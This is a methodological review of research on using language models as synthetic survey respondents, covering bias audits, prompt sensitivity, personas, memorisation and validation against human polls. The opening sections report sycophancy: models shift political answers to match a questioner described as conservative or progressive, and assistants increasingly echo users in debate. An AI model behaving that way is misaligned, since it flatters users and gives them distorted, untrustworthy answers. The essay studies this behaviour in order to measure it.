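Recent chatbots still lean left on American survey questions when researchers give them no persona. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave 1,540 of Pew's questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most clearly.

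They then took the 500 questions with the largest party gaps and added a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The question and the options stayed the same.

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats, range over six models (%) |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 |
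| Conservative Republican | 14–43 |

When the questioner was described as conservative, all six models switched from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. Describing the questioner as progressive changed the answers much less, partly because they were already near that end of the scale. When the questioner was described as a university researcher auditing AI, the results stayed within 5 points of those with no description.

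Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an audit question as coming from someone who wants a liberal answer. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which option the questioner would like to hear. With no description of the questioner, the models named the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive questioner and 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

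Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The opening "As a conservative Republican" is ambiguous, and a model could treat it as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the models predicted that a liberal answer would be welcome even when the prompt didn't mention politics. They also point out that a model's stated prediction of what the questioner wants may not be what produced its answer.

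They also note that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative, which they take as a sign of accommodation. This is weak evidence, since there were only six models and those furthest left had the most room to move.

A smaller test suggests that the default lean does not depend on the model thinking it is answering a researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the same 30 questions but described the questioner as a student doing homework, a retiree or an ordinary American. The student description made no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did. A user who doesn't reveal their politics will therefore probably get answers that lean left, while one who mentions being a conservative may get quite different answers.

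At a temperature of 1, the six models usually chose the same letter when the researchers repeated a question, so their answers, like text-davinci-003's, varied far less than a population's. The older base models' tendency to spread answers almost evenly across the options therefore had little effect on these results. A fixed preference for certain letters can't explain the reversal, because the letters and options were the same for every questioner.

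Longer conversations make a model's default answer even less informative. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes tests of 13 AI assistants with simulated users who were neutral, agreed with a position or disagreed with it. The median rate at which the assistants echoed the user rose from 50% under direct questioning to 79% in a debate. Most assistants that seemed to hold a firm opinion when asked directly mirrored the user when the user kept arguing.

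## Experiments that change the wording, the answer order or the prompt

In their audit, Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence about the questioner, and six chatbots' answers changed from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican. Other researchers have measured how far answers move after much smaller changes, such as reversing the answer options or misspelling a word. Survey methodologists have run similar experiments on people for decades, so the models' reactions can be compared with human ones.

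### How people react to the form of a question

A response bias is a shift in answers caused by the form of a question rather than its content. It often occurs because respondents settle for a satisfactory answer instead of working out the best one. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late options when they hear it read aloud. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that these order effects are generally modest.

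People also tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit known as acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. More people will say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, although the two mean the same thing. If a scale has no middle option, the many people who would have chosen it have to pick a side. When "don't know" is missing, some of the people who would have chosen it choose the middle option instead, which researchers call opinion floating. Typing errors in a question hardly affect people's answers.

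Argyle and colleagues had suggested using GPT-3 to try out question wordings before a human survey. That only works if rewording a question changes the model's answers when it changes people's answers, and not otherwise.

### The first comparison with human biases

In a study posted in 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues built 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of an original and a version with one change. Five kinds of change targeted known human biases: acquiescence (the tendency to agree), and the effects of answer order, of using "forbid" instead of "not allow", of leaving out a "don't know" option and of leaving out a middle option. Three other kinds, such as typing errors, were controls that should not change people's answers. The researchers tested nine models of different sizes and kinds of training, including open models from Meta's Llama 2 series and commercial ones from OpenAI.

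In one of Braun's acquiescence pairs, the original question asks whether respondents think of themselves more as sharers or as receivers of news on social media. The changed version asks "wouldn't you say" they are more of a sharer, with yes and no as the options. A model with the human bias toward agreeing would answer yes to the changed version more often than it chose "sharer" in the original.

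All nine models behaved in ways notably unlike people. For example, their answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction from people's on some changes, and they reacted significantly to controls. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), human-feedback training made the models less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to the controls, which is the opposite of what someone pretesting a questionnaire needs.

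The shifts caused by typing errors also weaken the evidence from cases where a model's answers changed in the same direction as people's. If any change to the prompt shifts a model's answers in a random direction, about half the shifts will match the human direction by chance.

### Answer order and spelling in later models

Rupprecht and colleagues later tested nine instruction-tuned models with 62 questions from the World Values Survey and no personas. They asked each model every question in its original form and in 11 altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 interviews. All nine models chose the same answer more often when it was last in the list than when it was first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000%, with the largest for Llama 3.1 8B.

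The title of their paper calls the models' biases human-like, but this preference for later options resembles that of people who hear the options read aloud. People who read a written list tend to favour the early options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found a preference for the letter A, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the models and the format.

The table shows how often a model's answers to a question stayed exactly the same after a change. The figures for misspelling and rephrasing come from *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which gives an overview of the same experiment.

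| Questions with identical answers after the change (%) | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options reversed | 50 | 69 | 68 | 8 |
| Middle option added or removed | 60 | 55 | 53 | 27 |
| "Don't know" removed | 73 | 76 | 81 | 39 |
| Random wrong letters | 52 | 68 | 58 | 32 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 76 | 73 | 65 | 31 |
| Question rephrased | 66 | 55 | 53 | 16 |

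For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, random wrong letters affected the answers to about as many questions as reversing the options did. Models in the 2023 study failed the controls in the same way.

But the measure counts a question as unchanged only if the two sets of 25 answers have exactly the same distribution. A model that chose evenly between two options would meet that standard only 11% of the time even if the prompt stayed the same. Some of the low scores therefore reflect sampling noise, especially those of small models, which answered more randomly. Noise is a weaker explanation for the preference for the last option, since it would not push all nine models in the same direction.

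When the scale included a middle option, the larger models' average answer moved towards the centre, somewhat as people's answers do. Removing "don't know" barely affected most of these models, but the answers of some smaller models moved weakly towards the middle.

Models' answers to opinion questions vary more with the prompt than their answers to factual ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four model families three sets of questions with correct answers and three sets about values or opinions. They set the temperature to 0 so that any change in the answer had to come from the prompt. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. Across all the changes, this share averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. It fell to 0.49 and 0.33 when they reordered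 the options. Replacing words with near-synonyms had little effect, with averages of 0.94 and 0.93.

Giving the model a persona does not remove the order effect. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the answer options moved the average answer of persona-prompted models by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again towards the later options. The researchers therefore reversed the options in half of the samples. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares people and models on the same short descriptions, also routinely uses both orders.

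Mixing the two answer orders balances their effects on the average but adds variation caused by the order itself. If one order raises answers by 0.10 and the other lowers them by 0.10, mixing them adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the variance. A model whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each order will appear to have a standard deviation of 0.22. A study of under-dispersion should therefore also measure the spread within each order.

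### Yes, no and "do you disagree?"

Braun thought the "don't you agree" wording of the 2023 test was a poor way to look for acquiescence, because a yes to such a question is ambiguous. That test also used only 176 questions. Braun's own experiment tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 7,602 legal texts in English, German and Polish.

Each text came with a choice between two labels, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Braun worded the choice in five ways, including a neutral version that named both labels. The other four named only the first label, asking whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether it didn't agree ("don't you agree"), and whether it disagreed. For four of the five wordings, the table gives the share of the 3,394 English texts on which the model rejected the first label. A consistent model would reject it equally often under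 each wording.

| Rejected the first label (%) | Neutral choice | "No" to "is it?" | "No" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 57 |

Braun concluded that, in English, models tend to answer "no" whether the word expresses agreement or disagreement. The rise from the first column to the second fits that conclusion, but the last column does not. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model had originally chosen the second label, even though a "no" to that question endorses the first label.

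In four of the five models, the "disagree" figure is 20 to 30 points higher than the "agree" figure, so those models said yes too often across the pair. A lean towards "no" would have raised the "agree" figures and lowered the "disagree" ones. If both wordings shift the answers by the same amount, each shift is half the gap, or 10 to 15 points, which is not far from the human estimate. The models may also have misprocessed the negative in "disagree", and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

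Braun's counts establish that the wording changed the answers a great deal. But Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and judging a contract clause is a different task from giving an opinion. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another worse.

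### The first token and the written answer

Researchers who rely on answer probabilities look only at the first token of a reply, but a chatbot may not begin with an answer letter. For example, it might give "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as its first word, and A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. A researcher who rescales the last three would record C as the favourite, with 50%, even though the reply that starts with "Sure" may go on to choose A or decline the question.

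Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option letter a model was most likely to start its reply with and the answer it actually wrote. They gave six chat models 414 of the Pew questions from OpinionQA, each with the options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply. The classifier matched 99% of the researchers' hand labels. The first letter and the written answer differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest.

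Refusals explain part of the mismatch, but a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer about half of the questions in its written responses, while Santurkar and colleagues, who read first tokens from other models, had reported few refusals.

Stricter instructions helped most models, though telling a model to start with a single letter did not remove the problem. Showing it an example of the format made the problem worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", C was the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. The options were shuffled, so their meaning can't explain the preference for C.

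For five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses a question in all ten orders counts as consistent. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (2024), tested more kinds of changes and also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first letter and written answer already agreed.

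These results matter most for audits of instruction-tuned models, including the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested. An audit meant to describe what users see needs to measure the written answer. The results apply less to the GPT-3 vote study, because it used a base model and an unfinished sentence that a candidate's name would naturally complete.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from simulated respondents, using 10 open models, American and German surveys and 32 million responses. They varied whether the options had index labels such as letters and whether their order was reversed. They then used Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how consistently each simulated respondent gave the same answer. Among the largest models, kappa was 0.27 when answers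 were taken from first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software restricted the model's output to valid options.

In both countries, the restricted written choice also predicted individual votes much better than first tokens did, but it made no significant difference on seven Pew questions about social change. Having the model write a percentage for every option worked best for predicting the distribution of answers within a group. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not consistently improve the results.

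Results also depend on whether the model sees one question at a time. Kreutner and colleagues repeated the feeling-thermometer study with ten newer models and compared asking the 16 questions separately, one after another in a single conversation, and all in one prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, using one prompt reduced the Wasserstein distance from the human ratings within groups by 8% compared with asking separately, while the average error for individuals barely changed. Using one prompt also took less than half the computing time. One small model did best with separate questions, so the researchers advise testing the formats for each model and task.

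### Speaking as a member of a group

A persona prompt usually names the group, as in "a Black woman" or "a person with impaired vision". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that such labels steer a model towards outsiders' views of the group. People writing online seldom state their own identity, and text that mentions an identity may well be written by someone outside that group.

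To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of someone with one of these identities living in America, and collected 100 answers per question. They used six measures to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to those of outsiders imitating them.

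The models' answers about what it is like to be a member of the group were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the count was 32 of 48 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The six measures use the same answers, so the comparisons overlap and 23 of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect was absent when the models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote one more positively.

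In one printed example of this problem, GPT-4 was prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. Its response was about being unable to fully see the images of crowds at the border, when it should have been about immigration policy.

Nearly every model also gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. Out of five possible categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. People had sorted their own answers while GPT-3.5 sorted the models', which could account for some of that difference, but the models' answers were also less varied on measures based on the text itself. A model whose developers had filtered moralising replies out of its training data gave less varied answers too, which suggests that safety training is not the only cause.

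Two remedies helped a little. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though it helped less with White participants. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but at 1.4 the text became incoherent and still varied less in meaning than people's answers.

A researcher who only wants varied ideas may not need identity labels. Personality types, political leanings or invented life details produced at least as much variety as race or gender. These alternatives don't help with a silicon sample, which has to represent particular groups, but the wording of the persona is another choice that can affect its results. Bisbee and colleagues had already found that opening with "I am" instead of "You are" softened ChatGPT's portrayal of the parties.

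### How far defensible choices can move a result

Each experiment described so far changed one or two features at a time. A researcher building a silicon sample has to choose all the settings at once, usually without knowing which are best. Cummins calls this analytic flexibility and measured it by running many reasonable combinations of settings on the same data.

The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins tested nine models, four at two levels of reasoning effort and five at four temperatures, for a total of 28 settings. Combining these with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions gave 252 configurations.

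| | Human data | Range over configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |
| Correlation with the same person's score, just-world belief | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Correlation with the same person's score, gut feelings | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |

Depending on the settings, a researcher could have reported that the two attitudes were strongly positively correlated, uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with full demographics in the prompt and one question asked at a time. When only the temperature changed, the estimate was 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

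Some of this variation is noise, since with 85 respondents chance alone could spread a couple of hundred correlations over roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The human benchmark is also imprecise. When Cummins randomly split the 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a typical configuration differed from the benchmark. But the observed range is much wider than chance would produce, and it was just as wide among configurations at temperature 0.

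No configuration was best on every measure. Those that ranked people more accurately on just-world belief tended to make larger errors in the correlation between the scales. How well a configuration matched the distribution of one scale did not predict how well it matched the other. More demographic detail improved the ranking of individuals, but it did not characterize the configurations that best predicted the correlation. One test checked whether a configuration predicted the correlation in half of the human sample better than the other half did, and the seven configurations that most often succeeded used little or no demographic detail.

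Cummins found the same inconsistency when re-running the GPT-3 interview study with newer models and 500 ANES respondents. Thirteen of the 66 configurations produced too few usable answers, partly because some models refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. Across the other 53, the median correlation between the human and synthetic patterns of association was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. The best configuration reached 0.84, but its average error in Cramér's V was 0.09, compared with 0.05 for GPT-3. It used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full demographics, settings that had done poorly at recovering the correlation between the two psychological scales.

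A researcher with some human data can use half of it to choose a configuration and the other half to test it. In the interview study, the chosen configuration's correlation fell only from 0.88 in the first half to 0.80 in the second. With the 85 people, the chosen configuration's correlation differed from the human one by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second. The method therefore needs a fairly large human sample, and silicon samples were supposed to avoid that expense.

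### What a reader needs to check a prompt

Anyone checking such a study needs the model's full version and the exact prompt, including the wording of the persona, any example answer, the labels and order of the options, and any earlier questions the model saw. Kamal and colleagues identify their models only by family, which they list as a limitation, and the results of Rupprecht and colleagues show how much two Llama models can differ.

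Researchers also have to report how they turned the model's output into answers. If they used first-token probabilities, they need to report how much probability fell outside the answer letters and how often the most likely letter matched the written reply. If they used written answers, they need to report the temperature, the number of runs, and the share of refusals and unusable replies. Results for each answer order, and for a harmless change such as a typo, let readers compare the effect being studied with the shift in answers that any edit would cause.

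Cummins adds that researchers should name the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating any data, and report the results of every plausible configuration afterward.

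## Tests on new questions, later events and other countries

Survey organisations had published many of the human results in these studies before developers collected the models' training text. The ANES, for example, makes its data public, and newspapers and textbooks discuss its findings. A model that matches such a survey may be repeating figures from its training text, which researchers call memorisation. Published breakdowns by party, age and race would be enough for it to give most personas a plausible reply, even if it had not memorised any individual's answers.

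Memorisation matters in practice because synthetic polls are most useful for questions that pollsters have rarely or never asked. Researchers can check for it with questions that people answered only after the model's training text ended. GPT-3's predictions for the 2020 election were a weak test of this kind because the prompt named each candidate's party.

### Memory, stereotype or inference

The title of Shor, Kennedy and Austin's *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) lists three ways a model could arrive at a person's opinion. If the model relies on memory, its accuracy should drop on questions that nobody had polled before it was trained. If it relies on stereotypes, it attaches a standard set of opinions to a label such as "Republican", so it can handle a new question on which the parties split in the usual way but will do badly with people whose other traits make them likely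 to disagree with their party. If it relies on inference, it combines all of a person's traits with knowledge of the issue, and it should do well both on new questions and with such people.

The researchers gave about 30 models the traits of more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American online survey. They asked for each person's position on 30 policies, on subjects such as abortion, guns and tariffs. The most accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of the real answers. Like Cohen's kappa in the GPT-3 study, the researchers' second measure allows for questions on which most people agree. It is the proportionate reduction in error:

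PRE = (E1 − E2) / E1

E1 is the number of errors from always guessing the majority answer, and E2 is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.35, which implies that the majority guess was right about 57% of the time. Newer models were not much better than old ones. GPT-5 mini matched 70.5% of the answers, compared with 69.9% for GPT-3.5. On the toplines, the average error over the 30 policies ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 points for the worst model.

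The evidence for stereotyping is fairly strong. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the person's party and used other traits much less accurately. For all but one model, the typical error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats or independents. GPT-3.5's average error was 18 points among Democrats and 30 among Republicans but 10 for the whole sample, because errors in different directions partly cancelled out.

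Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 are mixed. Its average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so being a Republican mattered more than being in a rare group. But it correctly identified which side the majority took on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The sample had only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures are uncertain by several points.

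In another test, the researchers kept the same facts in GPT-3.5's persona prompts but shuffled their order 100 times. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Some of that 20-point spread may be random. If each of the 200 personas had an independent 31% chance of expressing support, regardless of order, the highest and lowest of 100 runs would typically differ by about 16 points. Running one order many times would show how much of the spread comes from randomness rather than order.

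The study can't rule out that the models had memorized the published results, because the researchers chose 2021 as the last year they were reasonably certain all the models' training data covered. The size of the errors suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing those results, but a proper test of memory requires questions from after the training data ends.

### A pandemic and a war

GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used the model as a record of how Americans had talked about politics until then. They prompted it to speak as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and asked it about vaccines, masks and lockdowns.

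The simulated answers reproduced the real difference between the parties in 84% of cases, significantly more often than chance. The liberal persona was more likely to accept vaccination and support mask mandates and lockdowns, while the conservative one was more likely to call these personal decisions. The researchers also classified more than 4,500 written justifications, in which the two sides differed over freedom, safety, and trust in government and scientists. They concluded that the American split over COVID-19 mostly followed divisions that already existed in 2019.

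GPT-3 can't have memorised polls about a pandemic that began after its training data was collected. But the result doesn't show whether the model inferred people's views or repeated a stereotype, because the stereotype that conservatives dislike government mandates could have been enough to get most of these questions right. The result also concerns the difference between two groups, so the model's estimates of how many people in either group wanted a mask mandate could have been far off.

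*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on seven questions from the autumn 2022 Cooperative Election Study. The model's training data ended in September 2021. Each prompt described a person by ideology, age, gender and race, and asked for a number giving that person's position, followed by a letter to the editor written as that person. Five ideologies, four age bands, two genders and two racial categories made 80 combinations. The researchers collected 100 answers to each question for every combination, or 56,000 in all, for about $18.

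They then compared the average answers of the five ideological groups with those of real people. The third column shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the human figure.

| Question | Correlation across ideologies | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all abortions | 0.98 | 6 |
| Approve of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | 10 or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 0.93 | 38 |
| Background checks for gun buyers under 21 | 0.91 | 29 |
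| Increase fossil fuel production | 0.86 | 23 |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31 |

A high correlation across only five points is easy to get if opinion rises or falls steadily from left to right. Suppose real people's support for a policy is 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% from the most liberal group to the most conservative. A model that gives 5%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 95% has a correlation of 0.95 with them, even though it stretches a 40-point gap to 90 points. GPT-3.5 made this kind of error on drug imports and background checks, where its answers jumped suddenly between liberals and conservatives while the human answers changed gradually.

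The model did much worse on differences that don't follow ideology. It missed that older people feel safer around the police than younger people do, and that younger people are more opposed to producing fossil fuels. It also greatly overstated the gap between men and women on an abortion ban. Sanders and colleagues had deliberately picked questions on which demographic traits mattered more than usual, so this was a harder test than a typical set of political questions.

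The seventh question was whether the United States should stay out of the war in Ukraine after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Most people in the survey favoured American involvement, with little difference between liberals and conservatives. The model predicted much lower support, and it strongly predicted that very liberal people would be opposed. In one of its printed replies, a young liberal man objects to the cost of war and to America acting as the world's police force. Liberal opposition would have been a sensible guess about the Iraq war, but it did not account for what was different about Ukraine, including that a Democratic president supported the Ukrainian side.

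The human figure may also overstate how strongly people supported involvement. Respondents selected the statements they agreed with, and Sanders and colleagues counted anyone who didn't select "should not get involved" as strongly disagreeing with it. But people can leave a statement unselected without strongly disagreeing with it. This is unlikely to explain why the model predicted that the most liberal group would be so firmly opposed to involvement.

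The date of an event alone doesn't explain these results. The model's answers about abortion and the Supreme Court were its best, even though the Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022, which was also after the training data ended. In the autumn of 2022, opinion on those two subjects still followed ideology, as opinion on the pandemic had, but opinion on Ukraine did not. A model that extends old divisions to new events will be right when the public divides the same way, but pollsters usually ask about a new event to find out whether the public has done so.

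### Verasight's comparisons with its own polls

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of people, has published several tests of synthetic respondents since 2025. It has a commercial interest in the results, because it would lose business if synthetic respondents worked well. It has also published prompts and question wordings, and it had new human answers to compare with the synthetic ones.

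For the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) gave OpenAI models the traits of 1,500 adults whom Verasight had polled in June 2025. The models answered as each adult on Donald Trump's job approval and on which party's candidate they would support for Congress (the generic ballot). The average error in the share choosing each option ranged from 4 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 23 for the worst model. GPT-4o-mini put Trump's approval at 39%, compared with 42% among the real respondents.

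The errors were larger within groups, averaging 8 percentage points even for GPT-4o-mini. It estimated that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the poll. About 20% of the people who disapproved had a synthetic copy that approved, but errors in the other direction cancelled out much of this in the total.

Morris also asked about a proposal to limit cities' power to block new housing through zoning rules. The debate was recent, and the two parties had no clear positions on it. Among people, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to leave them alone and 29% didn't know. The model's figures were 59%, 41% and 0%. Even among people with an opinion, only 39% wanted to limit the rules, so the model wrongly showed majority support for the proposal.

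The later tests used newer models and more information. The table gives the average error in the share of respondents choosing each option.

| Published | Synthetic respondents | Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Copies of 1,500 adults | GPT-4o-mini | 4 on familiar political questions |
| September 2025 | The same design, plus voting records and an opinion on tariffs | GPT-5 | Under 1 on the generic ballot, 11.3 on immigration |
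| January 2026 | Copies of 2,000 adults | GPT-5.2 | 14.5 over 52 questions |
| June 2026 | 1,000 adults built from census records | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 over 16 questions |

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, expected the extra information to help in the September test. The version with the most information was the best on the generic ballot but the worst on Trump's approval, and a different configuration did best on each of three questions. A researcher who picked a configuration because it matched the last election would therefore have no assurance that it worked for anything else.

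The January test covered the widest range of subjects, with questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared human and model answers on 305 response options and found an average error of 14.5 points. That is very large, because questions had about six options each and the average option drew only 17% of respondents. The error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care.

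The model's smallest errors, of 4 points or less, were on whether protests by Black Lives Matter should face restrictions, whether capitalism works for the average American, and whether people would visit an imaginary theme park called Trump Land. The model probably didn't memorize the theme park result, since pollsters are unlikely to have published much about it, but the prompt included each person's 2024 vote, which largely predicts the answer. The largest errors, of around 30 points, were on whether people had received inadequate medical care and whether employers respect online degrees. The medical question is hard to predict from details such as age, income and party, which don't show whether someone's doctor made a mistake.

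The model did so badly on questions where people could tick several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of these averages. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had ticked.

### The strongest version of a synthetic poll

For the June 2026 test in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best system they could. They took 1,000 adults from census records instead of copying poll respondents as before, and used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to estimate each adult's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then reasoned about each person and gave a probability for every answer.

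The system missed Trump's approval by 2.1 points and the generic ballot by 1.8, which is close to the error of a real poll. If half the public gives a particular answer, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss that share by about 1.3 points on average through chance alone. The system's errors were much larger on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026 (12.8 points), whether they preferred tax cuts or social spending (11.0) and how willing they were to vote for a new party (10.1).

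Morris and colleagues point to the thousands of published polls on Trump as one reason for the good results. They also report that party, ideology and past vote explain more than 95% of the variance in presidential approval. Their test can't show whether familiarity or partisanship mattered more, because the familiar questions are also the partisan ones. The other questions suggest that partisanship matters at least as much as familiarity. The system was off by 4.6 points on whether the American operation against Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money, a recent event that divides the parties. It was off by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, which Americans have debated for decades.

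Its errors within the parties averaged 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The synthetic partisans were too moderate, whereas ChatGPT had made partisans too extreme on the feeling thermometer. The way the team built its respondents probably explains at least part of this reversal. They used separate statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology and vote from demographics and location. If half the people in a group are Democrats and half voted for Trump, drawing party and vote separately means that half of the group's synthetic Democrats will have voted for Trump, which pulls their answers towards the middle. The group's overall result can still be accurate, as Biden's share was when Sun and colleagues drew every trait at random.

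The researchers attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of overall error to estimating people's politics, and the rest to the language model. Increasing the number of synthetic people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding a summary of current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the model treated it as an instruction for every respondent and their opinions converged.

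The prompt gave expected rates of "don't know" answers, for example 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policies. This was a reasonable correction, because GPT-4o-mini had almost never chosen that answer in the first test. But it makes the system look slightly better than it is, since the accuracy on "don't know" came partly from the researchers' own knowledge of polls.

### Predicting the results of experiments

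Models have done considerably better at predicting the results of survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or no message, and compare their answers. The difference between the average answers of two groups is the treatment effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a variety of Americans who had read each message, and calculated the effects from its answers.

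The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was still high for experiments whose results weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 couldn't have been recalling those results. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

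These results are compatible with Verasight's because a treatment effect is a difference between two groups, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Here is an invented example with three messages about a policy.

| | Support among people (%) | Effect among people | Support in the model (%) | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 40 | – | 60 | – |
| Message A | 42 | 2 | 64 | 4 |
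| Message B | 43 | 3 | 66 | 6 |
| Message C | 46 | 6 | 72 | 12 |

The model ranks the messages perfectly, and its effects have a correlation of 1 with the real ones. As a poll it would be useless, since it shows a comfortable majority for a policy that most people don't support. More generally, suppose the model's average is a fixed function of the human one:

model average = a + b × human average

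The effect in the model is then b times the real effect. The constant a cancels out, and the correlation between the two sets of effects is 1 for any positive b. In the table, a is −20 and b is 2. The correlation also uses only averages, so a thousand synthetic respondents who all gave the same answer could score as well as a thousand who disagreed.

Steve Bickley, an outside researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. Halving the estimates would correct this on average, but a researcher would only know to do so after comparing the model with real experiments. As with ChatGPT's thermometer scores, a study planned around the uncorrected estimates would be too small, in this case with only a quarter of the participants it needed.

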